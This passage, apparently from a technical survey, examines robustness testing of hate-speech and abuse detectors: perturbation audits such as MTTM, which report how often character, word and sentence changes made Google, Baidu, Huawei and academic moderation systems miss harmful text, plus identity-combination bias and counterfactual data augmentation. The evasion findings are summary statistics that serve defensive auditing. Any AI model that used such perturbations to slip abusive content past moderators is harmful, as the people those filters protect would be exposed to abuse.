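|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects an attack on a target | Gemma | 24% | 37% |
| Rejects an attack on a target | Llama | 31% | 37% |
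| Rejects support for a hateful cause | Gemma | 33% | 36% |
| Rejects support for a hateful cause | Llama | 35% | 46% |

Calabrese and colleagues explain that these models became better at recognising insults and threats in unfamiliar places, so the fixed rules had more chances to flag a post. Training that helps a detector catch a familiar threat against an unusual target can therefore also make it flag more posts that object to such threats. The direct classifiers mostly avoided this problem. Gemma's false-flag rate on posts rejecting an attack fell from 41% to 29%.

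### Surface changes to moderation software

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared single and combined surface changes. It tested Google's Perspective, the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei, and two academic classifiers on abuse, spam and pornography. Each change is made at the character, word or sentence level and should leave the text as harmful as before. Each combined case has one character-level change and one word-level change.

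The seeds were harmful texts that the system had already flagged. The error rate is the share of altered texts that it no longer flagged. For abuse, the results by level were:

| System | Character level, average | Word level, average | Sentence level | Highest single change | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 49.2% | 70.8% | 41.7% | 83.9% | 75.1% |
| Baidu | 14.4% | 21.9% | 24.7% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
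| Huawei | 48.7% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 77.4% | 79.8% |
| Academic model | 79.5% | 86.1% | 4.6% | 91.2% | 90.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that combining changes can increase the error rate. Combined changes produce a higher error rate than the average single change at either level in all ten system-task pairs, but they exceed the most damaging single change in only three. In the other seven, an auditor who had run all the single changes would already have seen an error rate at least as high.

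The average is the fairer comparison because the combined figure covers 24 pairings of changes, both mild and severe. But even if the paired changes did not interact, the expected combined error rates, calculated from the product of the average pass rates, would be 85.2% for Google, 33.1% for Baidu, 76.5% for Huawei and 97.1% for the academic model. Only Huawei's observed rate is slightly higher than expected; the others are not higher.

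Google's results on pornography are the exception. Its average error rates were 25.2% for character-level changes and 23.9% for word-level changes, but 66.4% for the combinations, which is more than the other two rates added together. If every change and pairing was tried equally often on the same seeds, at least 17% of the combined cases must be failures that neither change caused alone. There were only 168 seeds, but the excess is much too large to dismiss as noise.

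These error rates leave out texts that a system missed from the start. Huawei's service flagged 598 of 1,515 abusive texts before any change, so its 79.8% error rate covers just that 39%. The study has no harmless seeds, so a service that flagged everything would have had an error rate of zero throughout.

Two annotators checked 100 texts for each single change and rated their harmfulness 4.51 out of 5 on average. They did not check texts with combined changes, so some of the errors found on those texts may not be real.

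Wang and colleagues then retrained a BERT abuse detector after adding 300 altered texts that it had missed. Its error rate fell on every kind of change:

| Level | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 43.9–71.3% | 0.0–3.0% |
| Word | 62.5–76.2% | 2.0–5.9% |
| Sentence | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Combined | 81.4% | 3.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. But all 300 added texts were harmful, so the detector may have learned to label altered text as harmful. The study can't rule this out because it didn't test altered versions of harmless comments. It is also unclear whether the 300 texts excluded combinations, so the fall from 81.4% to 3.5% is not clear evidence that training on single changes is enough.

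Training on a test suite can also make a model overfit to that suite. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found that training on HateCheck cases helped mostly with functionalities of the same class, while performance on ordinary hate speech data fell.

### Texts that name two identities

HateCheck's templates name one group at a time. Real posts often name two, and the two names can have different roles. "Norlander women are ruining this town" attacks people who belong to both groups, while "Norlanders are driving Sudlanders out of this town" accuses one group of harming another. Swapping the names in the second sentence changes which group is accused, so a tester should keep the two kinds of text separate.

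Separate tests for each identity can miss a bias that affects only people with both. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.7 gives these invented scores to four harmless sentences:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| A man from Sudland runs the bakery | 0.10 |
| A woman from Sudland runs the bakery | 0.18 |
| A man from Norland runs the bakery | 0.30 |
| A woman from Norland runs the bakery | 0.72 |

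Starting from the first sentence, the detector passes both single changes and fails the combination. All its errors concern Norlander women. A report by group would misleadingly suggest two general biases, because the detector wrongly flags half the sentences about women and half the sentences about Norlanders.

There is little direct evidence on how often combination-only failures occur. In Souani and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, they made up about 1.5% of the cases with two changed identity terms. That share is small, but if a particular pair of identities caused the failures, they would affect the same people each time. The study did not test abuse detectors, where identity terms usually matter more than in film reviews.

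Generating such texts automatically is also difficult. Casula and Tonelli asked several language models for posts with a given label about a given category of identity, such as age or religion. Where the output was usable, reviewers found that the label was right in 83% to 98% of the posts they checked, but the identity was right in only 36% to 72%. One request for a hateful post about age produced an insult about race. Since even a single requested identity is often wrong, a tester who asks for two should check for each separately or use templates.

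### Designing a combined test

Testing single changes first and then pairs, the order that suited TESTNAV's trade-offs, also suits abuse detectors, because in MTTM the worst single changes usually did as much damage as the combinations.

The next step is to choose pairs of changes that occur together in real posts. A tester can sample posts that moderators have reviewed, record the features in each one, and count how often each pair appears together. Counter-speech, for example, often combines a quotation with a negation. Wang and colleagues based their single changes on a study of 2,000 real messages, in which annotators judged that 121 of 1,476 harmful texts had been altered on purpose. But they paired the changes at random, so their combined error rate may give a lot of weight to pairs that users rarely produce.

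The test should still include a few unusual pairings, with their results reported separately. Calabrese and colleagues' threat experiment suggests that detectors can miss a familiar threat when it is paired with something unfamiliar. Unusual pairings can also become common after a news event, and they give the hatred directed at Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

The auditor should run all four versions of each seed and use enough seeds to catch rare failures. If 2% of seeds have a combination-only failure, a test with 50 seeds has a 36% chance of finding none. With 200 seeds, the chance falls to about 2%. The auditor needs this many seeds for each pair of changes and each group to be reported on, so it is better to test a few pairs with enough seeds than many pairs with too few.

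Half the seeds should be harmless, so that the auditor can report wrongly flagged and missed texts separately for each group. Two groups can have the same accuracy but opposite kinds of error. Suppose a detector is right on 90% of texts about each of two groups, Norlanders and Sudlanders, and each set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. It might wrongly flag 18% of the harmless texts about Norlanders and miss 2% of the abuse, but wrongly flag 2% of the harmless texts about Sudlanders and miss 18% of the abuse. Norlanders would then have many ordinary comments about themselves removed, while Sudlanders would see much more abuse.

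## Whether training on failures carries over to combinations

After an audit, developers usually add some of the failed cases, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrain the classifier. This can show why the classifier failed as well as repair it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags "Norlanders are not ruining this town". Its developers retrain it on a few hundred complaints negated with "not", then test it on a new form of denial, "It is a lie that Norlanders are ruining this town". If errors on such sentences also fall, the two kinds of failure probably had a common cause, such as ignoring denials. If they don't, the detector has probably learned only a pattern in the added cases, that "not" goes with harmless text.

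Extra training data of any kind can help, so the comparison needs a control, a second classifier that gets the same number of additional ordinary texts. CASPer's accuracy gains were measured without such a control, and MTTM's 300 added texts came from failures of all kinds, so neither result shows what carries over from one kind of change to another.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Most research on this question starts from counterfactually augmented data, which pairs training texts with edited versions that have a different label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes, and they spent about five minutes on each one. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and a Bi-LSTM,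 an older type of network, on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Both versions of 1,700 | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Adding edited versions of the reviews to the training data raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy on edited reviews by 36 points, whereas doubling the number of original reviews barely raised it. Simple classifiers trained only on the originals had treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The workers who edited the reviews had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each word appeared about equally often with both labels and stopped predicting either. BERT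 trained on the combined data also did better on reviews from other sources than BERT trained on 3,400 originals, by 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp.

A second experiment gives an early hint that such gains can be narrow. The task was to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, and Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit only one of the two sentences at a time. BERT trained on the original pairs was right on 39.7% of pairs with an edited first sentence and 59.5% of pairs with an edited second sentence. When it was trained on pairs with edited first sentences instead, its accuracy rose to 66.3% on edited first sentences but fell to 50.1% on edited second sentences.

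*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported weaker results for sentence pairs. Adding edited pairs helped on data from other sources, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs helped as much, and the edited pairs could make a model less robust on difficult examples.

### How edits can hide useful features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a text says that two children are eating, and workers always turn a true description of it into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on these pairs learns to compare the verbs. It doesn't learn to compare the numbers, because "two" appears equally often in true and false descriptions. If someone then changes "two" to "three", it may miss an error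 that a classifier trained on ordinary data might have caught.

They make the argument precise with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each text has two kinds of numerical feature:

useful features: x_r = y·μ_r + noise

coincidental features: x_s = y·μ_s + noise

The useful features are related to the label everywhere, while the coincidental ones are related to it only in the training data. A linear classifier fitted to the training data by least squares gives weight to both because both predict the label there. An ideal edit moves the useful features to the average for the opposite class, from y·μ_r to −y·μ_r, and leaves the coincidental ones unchanged. When the original and edited data are combined, the coincidental features are unrelated to the label and their weight falls to zero. But if the editors change only some of the useful features, the unchanged useful features also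 become unrelated to the label, and their weight falls to zero too.

Whether this does more harm than good depends on a, the share of the useful signal that the edited features carry. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the output of a classifier that uses only the useful features, on new data where the coincidental ones mean nothing. If all noise has variance 1 and both signals have strength 1, the errors are:

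without edited texts: 1/6

with edited texts: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

The error rises from 0.17 to 0.30 if the edited features carry a quarter of the signal, and falls to zero if they carry all of it. By these formulas, adding the edited texts raises the error whenever a is below 0.5. The paper gives a higher cut-off, (1 + √13)/6 or about 0.77, but this doesn't follow from its stated assumptions. With either value, the model supports the paper's point that editing only a minor feature can be worse than not editing at all.

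Joshi and He then sorted real edits to sentence pairs by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, half of them edited, and the comparison set had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on each type of edit:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
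| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The classifier did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs in 11 of the 15 comparisons on a type of edit absent from training. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacement carried over best, probably because it includes many smaller changes.

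The results were much better for a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage. Accuracy on unseen types of edit rose in 10 of 12 comparisons and fell in the other two, both after training on negation. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. The ordinary examples may have kept the unedited features useful, which would be a reason to mix edited examples into a large set of ordinary ones.

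Accuracy on a different collection also rose as the researchers included more types of edit while keeping the number of sentence pairs at 1,400. But training on the full set of edits made classifiers rely more on one known shortcut. Workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, so classifiers learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs.

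### Five kinds of change, separately and together

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tested transfer between kinds of change more directly. Their task was to decide whether a table of facts supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They took a RoBERTa model already trained for this and trained it further on statements with typos, negations, changed numbers, changed locations or paraphrases. Each of the single sets had 500 statements. The columns give accuracy in percent on new statements:

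| Further training | Typos | Negations | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 |
| Typos | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 75.3 |
| Negations | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| Numbers | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 | 62.1 |
| Locations | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Paraphrases | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 73.6 |
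| 100 of each | 56.0 | 58.5 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 66.0 | 70.4 |
| 500 of each | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 72.6 |

Training on negation improved the model's performance on negation by 25 points, the largest gain any perturbation had from its own training, but made it worse on typos, paraphrases and unaltered statements. Training on typos or paraphrases made it worse on negation. These results would be expected if training changed how sensitive the model was to small differences in wording. Typos and many paraphrases leave the label unchanged, so training on them would make the model less sensitive to such differences, while training on negations would make it more sensitive.

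Training on number changes helped with location changes almost as much as it helped with number changes, and the reverse was also true. This may be due to a pattern in the test cases rather than a shared cause of the failures. In the paper's examples, "over 5 years" becomes "over 10 years" and a publisher's Asian branch becomes its UK branch, and each edit turns a supported statement into a contradicted one. If most of the cases are like this, the model could do well on both sets by answering "contradicted" more often. The drop on unaltered statements, from 72.7% to 62.1% and 55.8%, fits this explanation. A tester can check it by including changes that make a false statement true.

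Training on a mix of all five kinds of change worked better than training on any single set. Even with 500 statements in total, 100 of each kind, the mix raised average accuracy across the five kinds by 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the best single set. With 500 of each kind, the gain was 8.5 points. Accuracy improved on negations, numbers and locations, but stayed slightly below its starting level on typos and paraphrases.

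Training on the five sets one after another was less reliable. The average change ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 1.9, depending on the order. In one sequence that began with numbers, accuracy on numbers fell from 67.2% before any of this training to 56.1% at the end. Developers who repair one weakness at a time should therefore rerun the earlier tests after each repair, or retrain on all the cases together.

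Large language models can also be given such cases in a prompt, without retraining. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an explanation of typos with worked examples, and its average accuracy on the five kinds of change rose from 57.6% to 67.1%. Most of this gain probably had little to do with typos, because worked examples of unaltered statements alone raised it to 64.2%. On negation, the unaltered examples led to higher accuracy than the typo prompt (69.6% against 65.3%).

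### The same pattern in models that score text

The more recent *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that find passages for a search query, models that rerank those passages, and reward models, which score chatbot answers. Like abuse detectors, these models turn a text into a score that irrelevant changes should not raise.

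The table shows results for the reranking models. For edits and word swaps, it gives the share of irrelevant passages that reached first place within 512 steps and, in brackets, the average number of steps. For insertions, it shows how often adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised its score. Lower shares and higher step counts are better.

| Trained against | Character and word edits | Guided word swaps | Inserted sentences |
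|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% |
| Character and word edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 23.0% |
| Guided word swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% |
| Insertions | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 0.2% |
| Combined methods | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 0.3% |

Training against edits protected fairly well against word swaps and vice versa, but neither helped with inserted sentences. Training against insertions nearly eliminated the weakness to insertions but made models slightly more vulnerable to edits and word swaps. Reward models were an exception, becoming somewhat more resistant to edits. The combined methods gave the broadest protection, though a specialised method sometimes did better on its own kind of change. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method protected perfectly against any kind of change. The high success rates for edits partly reflect the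 generous limit of 512 steps, so the step counts are more informative.

### Detectors of sexism and hate speech

For harmful language, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained BERT on ordinary texts alone or on an equal number of texts that included edited ones. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

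| Task | Same collection, ordinary | Same collection, with edits | Other collection, ordinary | Other collection, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In all three tasks, training on edited texts lowered scores on the original collection and raised them on a different one. The drop is partly a good sign, because some of the earlier accuracy came from coincidences in the original collection. For example, a simpler sexism classifier trained on ordinary texts relied on the word "football".

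The benefit did not clearly extend to changes that do not change the label. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, the score of the hate speech classifier trained with edits fell from 0.93 to 0.85, while the ordinary one's fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. For sentiment and sexism, scores fell slightly less for the classifiers trained with edits than for the ordinary ones.

Edits that changed gender words worked best for detecting sexism, while a varied set of edits worked best for detecting hate speech. Editing gender or identity words has a risk that follows from Joshi and He's argument. If editors usually make a sexist post harmless by removing the word "women", the classifier can learn that the word itself signals sexism. It would then flag more harmless posts about women, which is one of the faults that single group swaps test for.

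#### Edits by people and by language models

In *People Make Better Edits*, a follow-up study, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those by Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, an open language model. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data and tested it on several other collections. Average results were best with human edits for hate speech and with a mixture of human and automatic edits for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were almost as useful as the human ones, while those by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 were much less useful.

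The main reason was wrong labels. The researchers had assumed that every automatic edit reversed the label, but when two of them checked 100 edits per generator for each task, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not changed it. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, so the other two generators must have averaged about 79% and 84%. Flan-T5, for instance, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a sexist generalisation.

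People edited sexist posts by changing the words that made them sexist, an average of 2.4 tokens per post. Flan-T5 changed about as many (2.6) and ChatGPT changed 11.6, so larger edits don't solve the problem.

Two later methods try to control this automatically. Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025) present GENES in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*. GENES steers edits towards the target label and accepts only texts above a minimum similarity to the original. Training on its output gave the best macro F1 on two of three test sets. It sometimes beat training on edits from GPT-4o-mini, although GENES uses the smaller Flan-T5-Large. However, like other methods that filter by a fixed similarity limit, GENES will tend to exclude compound edits.

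In *Disarming Strategic Text*, Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025) use consensus among several language models to identify the words that break a moderation policy. A model then rewrites those words to comply, and a further check keeps only texts whose label has changed. On advertisements and toxic comments, training on these edited texts raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, by up to 6.3 points. The benefit peaked at a different proportion of edited texts for each task, so adding more is not always better.

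### Several kinds of change, or several changes in one text

Developers who train on several kinds of change can apply one change to each text or combine two or more in the same text. Gupta and colleagues' mixed training applied one change per text, and they name combining changes as future work. Tamber and colleagues' combined method also gave each text one randomly chosen kind of edit, either swap or insertion. Both studies show that varied training protects against a wider range of changes, but neither tests whether it protects against those changes in combination.

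Other training sets contain compound edits, but the researchers did not separate them from single ones. Using word lists, Sen and colleagues found that 98% of the edits to Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews changed emotional words and 75% changed a negation, so at least 73% must have changed both. The large gains on edited reviews may have depended on these combinations, or single changes might have done just as well.

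Calabrese and colleagues' threat experiment comes closest to an answer, because it tested familiar threats in unfamiliar contexts. Their TARGET benchmark is less suitable, because most of its tests also contain new parts. The researchers included new parts to cover realistic cases such as newly protected groups, and recombining only known parts can produce pairings that rarely occur in real posts. But a test of whether repairs carry over should use only known parts, since an unfamiliar part could itself cause a failure.

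#### An experiment to separate them

The experiment would start from one detector and six perturbations, which form 15 pairs. The developers set five pairs aside for testing, chosen so that each perturbation still appears in at least three of the other ten. They then train four versions of the detector, adding a different set of texts to the same ordinary data each time:

| Version | Ordinary texts added | Texts with one change | Texts with two changes | Changes in total |
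|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singles | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| More singles | 0 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Singles and pairs | 0 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |

A text with two changes gives the detector more training than a text with one. The third version controls for this difference. Without it, the last version could do better simply because its texts contain more changes.

All the test seeds should be new, and the developers should run each one unchanged, with each change alone, and with both changes together. They should first confirm that the versions trained on single changes pass more single-change tests than the control does, since otherwise there is no improvement to carry over to pairs. If those versions also do as well on the five held-out pairs as the version trained on pairs, training on single changes is enough for these perturbations. If the version trained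 on pairs does better only on the ten pairs it has seen, it has learned just those pairs. If it also does better on the five held-out pairs, training on some combinations helps with others.

The most direct measure is the rate of combination-only failures. The developers should count these on seeds where all the versions they are comparing pass both single changes, so that every version is tested on the same seeds. They need roughly 1,100 such seeds for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 2% one. They should report the overall pass rate too, because this selection leaves out the hardest seeds. They should also train each version several times with different random starting points, because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 5 points in Joshi and He's sentence-pair experiments.

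Whether training on single changes carries over to combinations could depend on which single changes are used. Suppose every negation in the training data turns an abusive text into a harmless one. A detector could then learn to treat any denial as a sign of harmless text. It would pass all the single tests but miss the abuse in "It is a lie that Norlanders are not ruining this town". The training data should therefore also include negations that turn a harmless text into an abusive one, such as changing "Norlanders belong in this town" to "Norlanders do not belong in this town". Negation alone then no longer predicts the label, so the detector has to take account of what the sentence denies.
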